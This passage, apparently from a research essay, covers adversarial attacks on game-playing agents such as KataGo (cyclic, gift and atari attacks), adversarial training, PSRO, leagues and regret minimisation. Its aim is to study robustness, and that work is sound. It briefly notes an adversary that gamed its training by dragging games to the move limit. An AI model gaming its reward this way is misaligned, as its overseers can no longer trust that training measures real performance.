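The time limits favoured Shin. The second game lasted about 4 hours and 50 minutes, and KataGo could have used at most about 50 minutes, so Shin had about four hours. He also had two days between games to think about what had gone wrong. People don't always adapt this quickly. Some players needed dozens of games to get the better of Leela at odds chess.

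### Why tricks that work stop being odd

A strategy that beats strong players soon becomes familiar. The loser looks for a refutation, other players copy the winner, and teachers pass on both the strategy and how to counter it. The Flying Dagger, named after the professional Mi Yuting, once troubled Go programs, but by 2026 Shin could use it to reduce his risk in a game he had to win.

In mirror Go, an older example, one player copies every move the other makes, reflected across the board. Go players have a name for this strategy and know ways to break the symmetry, even though it looks like nonsense. Wang and colleagues wrote a simple program that played this way, and it very occasionally beat the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search.

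Odd strategies that work on people become part of what experts study, so the ones that remain odd are mostly those that didn't work. Because of this selection effect, we will find few odd strategies that beat experts, even if experts once lost to many of them.

A community of players therefore acts as a long adversarial process. Each player looks for ways to beat the others, and everyone can learn from one person's defeat. Wu says that a large, endangered loop in a top professional game usually makes the Go news, so many players who have never had one in their own games can learn from it. In KataGo's self-play, the same game would be one among tens of millions.

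Some of the robustness we credit to an expert may come from this community. A closer human counterpart to KataGo would be someone who had learned Go alone, playing both sides of every game and never reading a book on it. We don't know how well such a person would cope with an odd opponent.

But the same community never discovered the cyclic attack, probably because players find only the tricks they are willing to try. Their respect for the program may have made the attack harder to find. 羊城晚报 observes that when a program leaves an unsettled group alone, its human opponent usually assumes it has an answer prepared. Someone who saw KataGo ignore a ring in danger might have assumed the same and left the ring alone too.

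In the earlier formula, d is probably high for short tricks that a player might try in an ordinary game, and much lower for long tricks that require playing badly first. A human weakness to such long tricks could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Training an adversary on a copy of human play

Researchers could make the test more equal by training an adversary against a network that imitates people, and then trying the adversary's strategy on real players. They can stop the network from learning while the adversary plays a million games against it, which they can't do with a person.

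Suitable networks already exist. In chess, the Maia networks predict which move a player of a given rating will make. The newest, Maia-3, was trained on fast games played on the website Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. According to *Chessformer* (2026), these games were sampled so that all skill levels counted equally. In Go, KataGo has a separate human-imitation network that, according to *Matilda* (2026), predicts moves for players of different strengths and from different eras.

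The adversary would use the imitation network to predict its opponent's replies, as the cyclic adversary used KataGo's network. The researchers would also have to keep the adversary from becoming a strong player, since ordinary programs already beat every human player. For example, they could train it against a network that imitates master-level play but reject any version that beat ordinary club players. A version that passed would be a real counterpart to the cyclic adversary.

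Strong players would then face this opponent without warning, and the researchers would record their first games separately from later ones. Another group could play an equally weak opponent whose strange style was not based on human mistakes, such as the original cyclic adversary. Comparing the two groups would show whether any losses came from a specific human weakness or just from surprise.

The experiment wouldn't need many people to detect a weakness as severe as KataGo's. If a strategy beat people 97% of the time, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least eight out of ten players would lose their first game. The experiment might not need much computing either, because most of the computing for the cyclic attack went into KataGo's long searches.

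Nobody appears to have run this experiment in 2025 or 2026. Dezfouli and colleagues followed the same steps in 2020, but with simple choices instead of a game of skill. The closest recent work is on the Leela programs that play chess at odds. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) changed how these programs search.

Joshi's method searches normally on Leela's own turns. On the opponent's turns, it searches normally up to a set number of visits and then fixes the share of visits each reply gets. Suppose the limit is five visits, and three went to one reply and two to another. From then on, the search sends 60% of its visits to the first reply and 40% to the second, even if later visits show that the first one loses. It therefore continues to allow for the opponent making that mistake.

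With queen odds and 20,000 positions per move, modelling the opponent's mistakes raised Leela's win rate against a fixed opponent from 25% to 82%. Joshi reports that the programs also gained about 150 rating points against people online, enough to expect a score of about 70% against an opponent at their old level. This is good evidence that such modelling helps, but the model is a weakened Leela, not a person, and the program using it is a very strong player.

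### How to read the results

The full experiment could mislead, because an adversary would look for positions where the copy plays badly, and the copy might be least like a person in those positions. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested an earlier Maia in unfamiliar positions by having it share control of a game with Leela. Maia still preferred captures and checks, as people tend to, but did not show the human reluctance to move pieces backwards. The test was fairly crude, and nobody was steering the games towards Maia's weaknesses.

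In Go, a network trained to copy human players might share KataGo's problem with loops. The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games misjudged loops badly. An adversary trained against a similar network could rediscover the cyclic attack, which people can stop by counting liberties.

Most copies also leave out what happened earlier in the game. *Otter* (2026) argues that a network given only the current position misses a player's momentum and tendencies, so it uses the game's history as well to make its predictions. This should make the copy more realistic within a game, but the copy would still have no memory of a trick that beat it the day before.

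Copying one particular professional would be harder still. According to *Matilda*, earlier researchers needed at least 5,000 of a player's games to adapt Maia to that player, about as many as in the imaginary 50-year career above. A newer method, Maia4All, needs only about 20. So an attack on an individual may be possible, though predicting someone's usual moves from 20 games is easier than predicting how they would respond to something they have never seen.

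With these problems in mind, each possible result would point towards a different explanation.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The adversary beats the copy, and keeps beating people | People have weaknesses like KataGo's, and unequal access hid them |
| It beats people at first, but soon stops | People fall for new tricks but learn from them |
| It beats the copy but not people, even in their first games | People are more robust than the copy, or the copy is inaccurate |
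| It can't beat the copy without becoming a strong player | Human-like play is hard to exploit, at least by this method |

The third result would need the most care. The researchers could compare people's moves with the copy's predictions up to the point where the trap should work. If people played as predicted and then found the defence, that would be good evidence that they check their first impressions, especially if they could explain the defence. If they had already played differently many moves earlier, the experiment would not have properly tested the attack. The researchers could then train the copy on those games and try again.

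## Training a Go program on the attacks that beat it

When a program loses to a trick, the obvious fix is to train it on that trick. Researchers call this adversarial training, and they have tried two forms of it in Go. KataGo's public training run started some practice games from positions that already contained a loop. Tseng and colleagues instead had a defender and an attacker take turns training against each other. Both resulting programs could stop the attacks they were trained on, but new attacks then beat them.

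### Starting the game with a ring on the board

In December 2022, the KataGo project started 0.08% of its self-play training games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's strategy. KataGo played both sides from there, and the network learned from the result. Go players online kept finding other loops that fooled KataGo, so the project added those too, and the share of games starting from such positions rose to a few tenths of a percent.

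Few training games start from these positions. KataGo's training site counted about 408,000 new games in one week of late 2026, and 0.08% of that would be about 330. But each of these games starts where the network's judgement is wrong, a point the adversary needs a hundred moves or more to reach. The method depends on one copy of the network capturing the ring, because otherwise the result teaches the network nothing about the danger. Someone also has to know which positions to write down.

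Training KataGo on the attacks worked well against the original attack. Without search, KataGo's June 2022 network (with the passing patch) had lost every test game to the cyclic adversary. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the May 2023 network, also without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the same adversary. By December 2023, KataGo no longer lost any games to it.

However, Wang and colleagues also trained the adversary further against the May 2023 network, and it then won 47% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues trained that version further against newer KataGo networks as they came out. The resulting adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which the researchers took as a sign that KataGo had fewer weak spots left.

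In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. By May the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained another adversary, which made a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. They stopped training the adversary while it was still improving.

The larger-ring attack also worked on the December 2023 network. At 65,536 visits it won 35% of games, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against that network. So the weakness predated the February repair, which fixed one kind of ring but not this one.

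Attacking KataGo by hand did become harder. Pelrine tried the new attacks on the December 2023 network. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports more than 20 failed attempts at the attack with the fixed inner shape before a win at 512 visits. KataGo kept defending in time. In the winning game, Pelrine threatened to cut off a valuable tail of stones while filling the ring's liberties. KataGo gave up the tail, which was reasonable, but then played elsewhere and lost the ring as well. The attack with the larger ring was easier, and Pelrine won with it at 4,096 visits after only two failures.

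### The gift attack

One of the new attacks didn't involve a loop. To find a different kind of attack, Tseng and colleagues started training from an early version of the original adversary that hadn't yet relied on loops. The resulting attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

The attack gets KataGo to give away two stones. Suppose KataGo is White and has a stone on the middle one of three points in a row, with the other two points empty. Black, the adversary, has a nearby group with one eye, and the group will die unless it gets a second.

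1. White plays on the left point, for no good reason. Its two stones now have one liberty between them, the right point.
2. Black plays on the right point and captures both stones.
3. White wants to play on the middle point again, which would capture the black stone that has just arrived. But the board would then look exactly as it did before step 1, and the rules forbid repeating a position.

White has to play somewhere else, and Black uses the time to make the second eye. A group that KataGo had rightly considered dead is now permanently alive. (Some versions of the rule also take into account whose turn it is. Those would allow the recapture, because White was to move before step 1 and Black would be to move after step 3.)

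In one game on the project's website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It offered its first gift at move 206, which did no harm, and kept offering similar ones. The adversary then made an eye at the top of the board, so that another gift there would save the adversary's group. KataGo made that gift at move 344. It still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

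A person would not play the first move. In the example, White can instead connect the middle stone to safety by playing on the right point. The gift would gain White nothing even if the rules allowed the recapture. KataGo's network receives a list of moves that the repetition rule currently forbids, but at step 1 the recapture isn't on it yet, so the network has to predict that the move will be forbidden.

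Wu suspects that the network has overgeneralised. Similar shapes come up in ordinary games after a different order of moves, and the extra stone is harmless there. Wu also found that older KataGo networks misjudge these positions, which suggests that the training on loops did not cause the weakness.

This flaw was much easier to fix than the loop flaw. After the project added gift positions to the training, the same adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network. The flaw was never much use to a human attacker. Pelrine exploited it against KataGo at one visit per move, but KataGo didn't offer the gift at 256 or 512 visits.

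### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only the weaknesses that somebody has noticed. Tseng and colleagues wanted a process that would find and repair weaknesses by itself, so they began with the June 2022 KataGo network as the defender and the original cyclic adversary as the attacker, and repeated two steps:

1. Train the defender until its win rate against the current attacker stops rising. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the attacker and the rest against itself.
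2. Freeze the defender and train the attacker against it, until the attacker wins most games at a chosen level of search or reaches a limit on computing.

Playing 18% of training games against the attacker was a compromise. In trial runs, the defender often became much worse at ordinary Go if a fifth or more of its training data came from such games, and it learned the defence slowly if a twentieth or less did. At 18% of games, the share of data was about a tenth, because the defender learned only from its own moves in games against the attacker.

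After nine rounds, the final defender could beat all of the first eight attackers. Defenders did not forget the old attacks because games from earlier rounds stayed in the training data. Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against its latest attacker at 256 visits, but rarely reached 100%, even though the attackers still played terribly by normal standards.

The defender lost general strength in the process. With 4,096 visits each, the June 2022 network it started from beat it in 66% of games, a gap of about 115 rating points. Some of the loss may instead have come from switching off several of KataGo's usual training options, which the researchers did to keep the experiment simple.

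The ninth attacker then trained against the final defender and won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. It still captured a ring of the defender's stones, but this ring surrounded a small diamond of four stones. The second attacker had put a very large group inside the ring. The attackers in rounds four to six had first marked out their own territory, then let the defender invade and cut off the stones that would end up inside the ring. No defender had trained on the ninth attacker's games, so a tenth round would probably have stopped it. It is unknown whether a tenth attacker could then have found another way to win.

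### The atari attack

Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker only against the final defender, since an outside attacker would not have taken part in all nine rounds. It started from the same early version as the gift adversary. Its training took about 5% as much computing as the defender's, and it won 81% of games against the defender at 512 visits.

This attacker leaves many of its stones in atari, meaning the defender could capture them on its next move, but the defender mostly ignores them. Meanwhile, the attacker gets the defender to build a ring held together by bamboo joints, which are pairs of stones that an opponent normally cannot separate.

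*Iterated adversarial training*, also on the project's website, follows one game to the end. The defender's ring was in place by move 102, and the attacker spent over a hundred moves surrounding it. At move 217 the attacker threatened to break a bamboo joint. The defender connected at moves 218 and 220, as players nearly always should, but each connection used up one of the ring's liberties. At move 222 the defender made a fatal mistake, and the attacker captured the ring on the next move.

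A person only needs to avoid filling the ring's last liberty. Almost any other move is better, and capturing one of the stones in atari is the natural choice. Go players learn this sort of thing in their first weeks, although a tired player who connects bamboo joints by habit could presumably make the same mistake.

A second fresh attacker passed for its first few moves and then built a more conventional ring. It also won most of its games at 512 visits, but both attacks almost stopped working at 4,096, and further training didn't help either attacker. This is the nine-round method's best result, because neither fresh attacker found a way to beat the defender when it searched heavily, although the ninth attacker shows that one existed.

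### What an attack costs

Tseng and colleagues measure progress of this kind with what they call training-compute robustness, which is the least computing that anyone would need to train a successful attacker. For a player π and a level p, we can write it as

R(π, p) = min over T of the computing that T uses, where T produces an attacker that beats π in at least a share 1 − p of games

Here T ranges over possible training methods, and the attacker may not use more computing per move than π does. Dividing R by the computing used to train π gives a relative version. At p = 0.5, where the attacker has to win half its games, this ratio can't be more than 1, because repeating π's training would produce a player that wins half its games against π.

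Each successful attack gives only an upper limit on R, because an untried training method might produce an attack that takes less compute. The compute figures below are in days on one graphics processor and include training the earlier adversaries from which each attacker started.

| Network attacked | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Cost in processor-days | Share of the network's own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
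| June 2022 | Original ring | 97% at 4,096 visits | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023 | Original ring, retrained | 47% at 4,096 | 3,378 | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 65% at 4,096 | 4,476 | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 1,865 | 6% |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 75% at 4,096 | 3,671 | 9% |
| Nine-round defender | Ninth attacker | 59% at 4,096 | 7,337 | 26% |
| Nine-round defender | Atari | 81% at 512 | 1,401 | 5% |

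The nine-round defender gives the clearest comparison because it started out as the June 2022 network. The only known attacker that beats it most of the time at 4,096 visits took over three times as much compute to train as the original adversary, and it wins far less often. For KataGo's own networks, the compute needed to train a strong attack rose by about two-thirds between June 2022 and May 2024, while KataGo's total training compute nearly doubled, so the attack needed a slightly smaller share of KataGo's training compute.

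These totals also overstate the compute an attack takes for someone who already has an earlier adversary. The large-ring adversary needed 293 processor-days of new training, less than 1% of what KataGo had used by then.

Training a program to defend against a known attack takes even less computation. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 processor-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the defender took 8 processor-days and the attacker took 1,195, though the researchers later thought that about 420 of the attacker's processor-days were wasted on badly chosen practice opponents.

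The defender has to find and repair every weakness, because an attacker needs only one. The nine-round method therefore spends nearly all its computing on searching for attacks. Progress in that search is also hard to predict. Three of the nine attackers got stuck and did poorly even against defenders that the ninth attacker could later beat. In another run, the researchers gave the attacker a head start by beginning from KataGo's own network, but its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps.

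The gift adversary failed differently, at one point dragging out 59% of its training games to the 900-move limit, where the computer scored whatever was on the board. It stopped only when the researchers made such a game count as worse than an ordinary loss.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program fully robust, if someone finds a much more efficient way to generate the attacks.

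### Why examples did not teach the concept

Tseng and colleagues expect that a person who knew how to stop one of these rings would almost certainly know how to stop the others. The networks had thousands of chances to learn the defense but still failed when the details changed.

A likely reason is that training rewards correct answers on the examples, however the network gets them. If a small adjustment makes the network treat rings like those in its data as dangerous, the errors on those examples disappear, and so does the pressure to learn a general way of counting. The next attacker then searches for a ring that the adjustment doesn't cover.

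The network also can't treat every ring-shaped group as weak, because some of them live. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes one that players call the two-headed dragon. Players usually judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is normally false, because the opponent can cut apart the stones around it and capture some of them. Both eyes of a two-headed dragon fail this test, but the group lives because it forms a loop in which each part touches both eyes. Wu says this confuses people at first too, although they usually understand it soon after somebody explains it.

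Wu is less surprised by the failures than Tseng and colleagues are, because fights involving loops vary so much tactically. The groups may or may not share liberties, and some liberties take an extra move to fill. A big eye counts for more liberties than a small one. There may be a ko, where the players take turns capturing a single stone in the same place, and three or four groups may be fighting at once.

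The number of kinds of fight grows quickly, as a rough calculation shows, using categories chosen only for illustration. Suppose the ring is short, medium or long and has no eye, a small eye or a big one. The stones inside are dead, unsettled or alive. The two groups share no liberties, one or several, and there either is a ko or there isn't. These categories give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 162 kinds of fight, even before counting each group's liberties. The nine attackers took an average of about 570 processor-days each. At that rate, finding one attack of every kind would take about 92,000 processor-days, more than twice what KataGo's whole training had used by May 2024. The actual total could be much lower, because training on one kind surely helps with some others and hand-written positions take far less processor time.

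Wu's point explains why a network that learns each kind separately would need so many examples, but not why it learns them separately, since ordinary capturing races vary just as much and KataGo handles those well.

There is one hint that some learning did carry over from one kind of ring to another. When KataGo first trained on loops, the original adversary's win rate took several hundred million training steps to fall sharply. The second repair, in February 2024, worked faster. Earlier practice with rings may explain the difference, but so may the new type of network KataGo had switched to in the meantime.

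### KataGo's networks since 2024

The newest network in these experiments is from May 2024. A larger and stronger type of KataGo network came out the same month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because their software would have needed extra work to run it.

KataGo has since moved to transformers. Its training site announced support for them in July 2026, and the first ones joined the main training run on 25 August. A transformer is now the strongest network with a reliable rating, though according to a September note, training problems are probably still limiting the transformers' strength. The site's update notes don't mention cyclic attacks, and nobody appears to have published an attempt to train an adversary against any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026.

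The ratings can't fill that gap because they come entirely from games between KataGo networks, so a weakness they all share would not affect the results. Switching to transformers probably didn't solve the problem by itself, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built also lost to cyclic attacks. But that transformer had no special training on loops, while KataGo's new ones have presumably learned from data that include them.

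The best available account of KataGo's current defences comes from Wu, who says in the Go Magic interview that the program now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but still misjudges specific combinations. Wu calls the weakness "still unsolved" as a research problem. Wu gives no figures, and old positions are an easy test for a network that has trained on similar ones.

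Running the existing adversaries against the new transformers would be an easy first check, but even if the transformers won every game, that would be little evidence that they are robust. The December 2023 network never lost to the original adversary, but a retrained version of that adversary then beat it in 65% of games.

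## Training against varied opponents, and agents that adapt

Each of KataGo's repairs responded to one attack. Other training methods try to make an agent robust before anyone attacks it, either by training it against more varied opponents or by letting it change its play once it has seen how an opponent behaves. These methods mostly imitate varied experience or adaptation, two of the four possible sources of human robustness discussed in earlier sections. The other two are sound concepts and checking.

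### Why self-play can go round in circles

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by always training against its latest version. If that version plays rock, the next learns to play paper, the one after that scissors, and then rock again, in an endless cycle. Each version beats the one before it in every round, so training seems to go well, but every version has the maximum exploitability of 1.

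A small change fixes this. In a method known as fictitious play, each new choice is the best response to the average of all earlier choices. If the agent starts with a single rock and sticks with its current choice in a tie, it next plays paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on. The runs get longer, but the average evens out:

| Rounds so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
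|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 46 | 22% | 33% | 46% | 0.13 |
| 1,306 | 31% | 33% | 36% | 0.02 |

The agent then has to play the average mix. Its latest choice is still a single fixed option, which is as exploitable as ever.

Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such a strategy has zero exploitability. But the idealised versions assume that each new agent is a best response. Finding a best response is trivial in rock-paper-scissors, but in Go it took a long, dedicated search to find even one good response to KataGo. So the gap in KataGo's play may exist because self-play failed to find the response that would have started the next turn of the cycle,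 rather than because of cycling itself.

### Do cycles shrink as players improve?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argued that cycles matter less among very strong players. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is the amount of cycling at that strength. As *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) explains the idea, average players form many cycles, while very weak and very strong ones form few. In this picture, small populations of agents can get stuck cycling at the wide levels, but large enough populations improve past them.

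The cycle formed by KataGo, the novice and the adversary is hard to reconcile with this claim. Suppose two players each had to choose one of the three to play for them, and that KataGo always beat the novice, the novice always beat the adversary, and the adversary beat KataGo 97.3% of the time. The unexploitable strategy would be to choose KataGo 34% of the time, the adversary 34% and the novice 32%, so KataGo's enormous advantage over the novice in ordinary play would barely affect the choice.

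The claim could still hold close to perfect play. KataGo is much stronger than any person, but nobody knows how close it is to perfect, so it may be far from the narrow tip of the spinning top. The evidence also depends on which strategies researchers include. A survey of ordinary Go players and programs would have found almost no cycles involving KataGo, because none of them played like the adversary. Czarnecki and colleagues tested Go only on a 3-by-3 board, and *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) calls measuring the size of the cyclic part an open challenge.

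Cycles are easy to find among trained agents in at least one other game. Ananda Kumar (2026), in *Alpha-Kitten*, trained agents to play Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden cards and a lot of luck. Among the best 20 agents, 15% of trios formed a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If every match were a coin toss, 25% would. These agents were the best in one project, but not necessarily strong players.

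Czarnecki and colleagues also suggest that learning algorithms may be more prone to cycles than people are. That seems plausible for an agent that trains only against its latest version, since people remember old strategies and can go back to them.

### A growing pool of best responses

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, keep the old strategies and choose carefully how to train against them. The method repeats four steps:

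1. Play every strategy in the pool against every other and record the results in a table.
2. Find the equilibrium of the smaller game in which players may only choose strategies from the pool.
3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against that equilibrium mixture.
4. Add the new agent to the pool, and stop when a new agent no longer gains anything.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool starts with an agent that plays rock, the first agent added plays paper. The equilibrium between those two is to play only paper, so the next agent plays scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each equally often. No reply gains anything against that mix, so the loop stops.

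In any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this loop ends at an equilibrium if each new agent is an exact best response, though it may first have to add a huge number of strategies. With neural networks, the stopping condition is unreliable because a new agent that gains nothing may just have been trained badly. Stopping a PSRO run during the cyclic adversary's long spell without progress would have led to the false conclusion that KataGo had no weakness to exploit.

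The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go roughly resembled PSRO, but each defender trained against itself and the latest attacker, not against a calculated mixture of opponents. *Learning to Contest* (2026) compares training against one fixed adversary with training against a growing pool of learned ones, in a task where agents have to share fairly and a defector tries to take more. On a scale where 1 is the fair outcome and 6 is the result with no protection, a trained defector reached 1.90 to 2.24 against agents that had trained with only the fixed adversary, but 1.20 to 1.51 against those trained with the pool. However, when competition was most intense, a simple defector that always claimed everything got more than the trained one. The trained defector backed down when the others resisted, so results against it overstated the strength of the defence.

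PSRO simulates varied experience more efficiently than ordinary practice provides it, because each new opponent targets one of the agent's current weaknesses. It does nothing to change how the network represents a position, so the network could still learn a separate response to each opponent.

### Leagues with specialist attackers

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, learned in a league with three kinds of agent. The main agents trained against the whole league, including frozen copies of earlier members. Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Exploiters did not have to be good at StarCraft in general, so they could expose weaknesses much as the adversaries in Go did, but while the main agents were still learning.

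A league needs a rule for choosing opponents. Ananda Kumar used one of AlphaStar's, which gives each opponent a weight of

w = x(1 − x)

where x is the agent's average score against that opponent. An even opponent gets 0.25, the highest possible weight. The rule saves time on games that are hopeless or too easy, but it would be a poor way to repair a serious weakness. An opponent that wins 97% of its games gets only 0.029, the same as one that loses 97%. A weight of 1 − x would give the dangerous opponent 0.97 and the harmless one 0.03.

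There is no proof that a league of this kind reaches an equilibrium. How well it works depends on whether the exploiters find the weaknesses that matter and whether the main agents face enough opponents that play differently from them.

Ananda Kumar tested the effect of unfamiliar play by comparing two versions of training that differed in one setting. Both used 30 fixed opponents and a growing number of the agent's earlier copies, but one version chose a fixed opponent at least 40% of the time.

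| | No minimum | At least 40% fixed opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of two language models against the agents | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Agents' win rate against a random player | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| Agents' win rate against a rule-based program | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Average rank among the 20 best trained agents | 14.0 | 17.7 |

More varied practice seems to have helped against outsiders and hurt slightly against other trained agents. But the fixed opponents in training included the random player and the rule-based program, so only the language models were new. They were also weak, and one won only half its games against the random player. The experiment therefore shows better play against weak, unfamiliar opponents, but not against an opponent that trains to find mistakes. Some of the difference could also be luck, because there was only one training run for each combination of settings.

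Other projects mix opponents in similar ways. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a racing agent trained against its own earlier versions 75% of the time and against opponents drawn from 20 fixed drivers the rest of the time. Four of those drivers had learned only to drive fast laps and ignored other cars. Including them is a simple way to add odd opponents to training.

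A league resembles the community of Go players described earlier, but it leaves out checking, and a main agent frozen after training no longer learns from its defeats.

### Fresh exploiters in Street Fighter

The best test of these methods is to freeze the finished agent and train a new opponent, called an exploiter, against it. Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports such a test, from work first published in 2024, in the fighting game Street Fighter II. Both players controlled the character Ryu. The researchers took the highest-rated agent from each training method and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. They used PPO, the learning method behind several of the Atari agents described earlier. The table gives the exploiter's win rate against agents trained for the left and right sides of the screen.

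| How the agent trained | Training steps per side | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Only against the game's built-in opponent | not given | 99% / 99% |
| Against another agent learning at the same time | about 46 million | 96% / 91% |
| The same, with the two learning at different speeds | about 50 million | 96% / 90% |
| Against a history of past versions | about 250 million | 100% / 95% |
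| PSRO | about 170 million | 97% / 88% |
| League | about 640 million | 94% / 94% |

League and PSRO agents were harder to exploit than the agent that had trained only against the built-in opponent, but every agent lost at least 88% of the time. The differences were small, and each test was run only three times. Two agents that learned together did about as well as the league, with less than a tenth of the training. Training against an opponent that also learns may have helped more than training against many kinds of opponent.

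Results inside the league gave little sign of this. At one stage of training, the main agent on the left beat every agent on the right except its own counterpart, but a new exploiter later beat the best league agent 94% of the time. People could also exploit the agents, beating them fairly consistently by combining a defensive stance with well-timed low kicks.

These agents were not superhuman, and most ranked below the built-in opponent on its hardest setting. They also learned from screen images and did not use search. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much league training would help a program as strong as KataGo, but it gives no reason to expect varied opponents to be enough.

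### Playing so that no opponent can gain

The strongest poker methods look for a strategy that no opponent can exploit, however odd. One family does this by minimising regret, which measures how much better a player would have done with a different choice. After T rounds, the regret for action a is

R(a) = Σ [u(a, t) − u(t)]

where u(t) is the player's payoff in round t, u(a, t) is what a would have earned, and the sum runs over all rounds so far. In the next round, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, and counts negative regrets as zero. If a player loses with rock against paper, the payoff is −1. Paper would have earned 0 and scissors 1, so their regrets are 1 and 2, and the player next chooses paper a third of the time and scissors two-thirds.

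If both players do this for long enough, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. The proof again requires a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In poker, counterfactual regret minimisation applies the idea at every decision point, weighting each one by how likely the cards and the opponent's play are to lead there. The player's own habits don't reduce that weight, so the player also learns what to do in positions it normally avoids.

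A player with an exact equilibrium strategy does not need to recognise an odd opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) explains that in two-player poker, such a strategy never loses money on average to any opponent if the players take each seat equally often, but it gives up the extra winnings available from a weak one. It may even respond badly to a blunder, as long as the opponent ends up no better off than with correct play.

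Tseng and colleagues suggest that alternatives to self-play, such as counterfactual regret minimisation, might be more robust. But Go has far too many decision points to consider them all, and a network that estimates the regrets could misjudge a ring just as KataGo's does. The method's main advantage in poker is that it learns how to mix choices when cards are hidden. Go has no hidden information, so this advantage is unlikely to correct KataGo's misjudgement.

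Regularised learning reaches an equilibrium by another route. DeepMind used it in 2022 for DeepNash, which plays Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identities of each other's pieces. When two agents both keep adjusting to each other, their strategies can circle the equilibrium without reaching it. The method adds a penalty that pulls each player towards a reference strategy:

adjusted reward for a = reward for a − η · log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

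Here π(a) is the probability that the player chooses a, π_ref(a) is its probability under the reference, and η sets the strength of the pull. The opponent's penalty counts as a gain for the player, which keeps the game zero-sum. With this penalty, the strategies settle at a point between the reference and the equilibrium. That point becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In rock-paper-scissors with η = 0.2, each repetition cuts the remaining distance to about a third once the strategies are near the equal mix.

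The proof of convergence assumes exact updates, which a network can only approximate. DeepNash became one of the highest-ranked players on an online Stratego site. A 2025 program, Ataraxos, added search during play and reached a superhuman level, but neither result measures how exploitable the program is.

Neither approach closely imitates people. Regret minimisation is the closest to checking, because it compares every option at each decision, but it does this during training, not when something looks wrong in a game. Instead of adapting, both approaches use a strategy that would not need to adapt if it were exact.

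### Sensible partners and more varied attacks

Lauffer and colleagues also train agents with Rational Policy Gradient, the method that exposed the clockwise cook. Suppose two partners score 1 if they choose the same side of a corridor and 0 if they don't, but one of them can also block the corridor, which makes both lose a point. In ordinary adversarial training, that partner always blocks. Rational Policy Gradient's rule against sabotage requires the partner's behaviour to make sense with somebody, so it can only pick a side. The other agent then does best by choosing each side half the time, for an average score of 0.5.

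To enforce this rule, Lauffer and colleagues give each attacking agent a training partner called a manipulator. The attacking agent learns only to play well with its manipulator, so its behaviour always suits at least one partner. The manipulator calculates how the agent's next learning steps will change it, and acts so that those changes expose a weakness in the victim. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

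One version of the method trains a population whose members develop different sensible strategies. In a kitchen game where one cook passes onions to another, its agents played the receiving cook almost perfectly with partners from every training method compared. In a coin-collecting game where players score by gathering the same colour, the agents sometimes began with different colours and then switched to match. Self-play agents in the kitchen game lacked this simple form of adaptation.

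These agents could cope with varied partners but were still vulnerable to an attacker. In a version of the coin game where players couldn't see each other's position, they scored 0.98 in training. Their score fell to 0.25 with a partner trained so that another agent could work with it but they couldn't. Agents trained with that kind of partner scored 0.93 in training and 0.84 under the same attack. In games like Go, requiring that another agent could work with the partner doesn't exclude the most damaging attacks, so the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

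Samvelyan developed MAESTRO, which widens the range of training in competitive games by choosing the opponent and the environment together, for example a particular racing rival on a particular track. It chooses them together because the hardest opponent and the hardest track don't necessarily make the hardest combination, and it favours the combinations with the highest estimated regret. In Go, a similar method could look for starting positions and opponents that are dangerous only together.

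*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for many ways to beat each opponent instead of one. It keeps the best strategy of each behavioural type, then selects a varied set of these as opponents for the other side to beat. It can measure variety by whether strategies do badly against different opponents. In Pong and two chasing games, selecting this way produced better and more varied strategies than selecting by behaviour alone. A search like this might have found several kinds of ring attack in one round, whereas each of the nine rounds produced one attacker. Unlike the program described earlier that worked out the rules of video games, neither method gives an agent a rule for judging an unfamiliar case.

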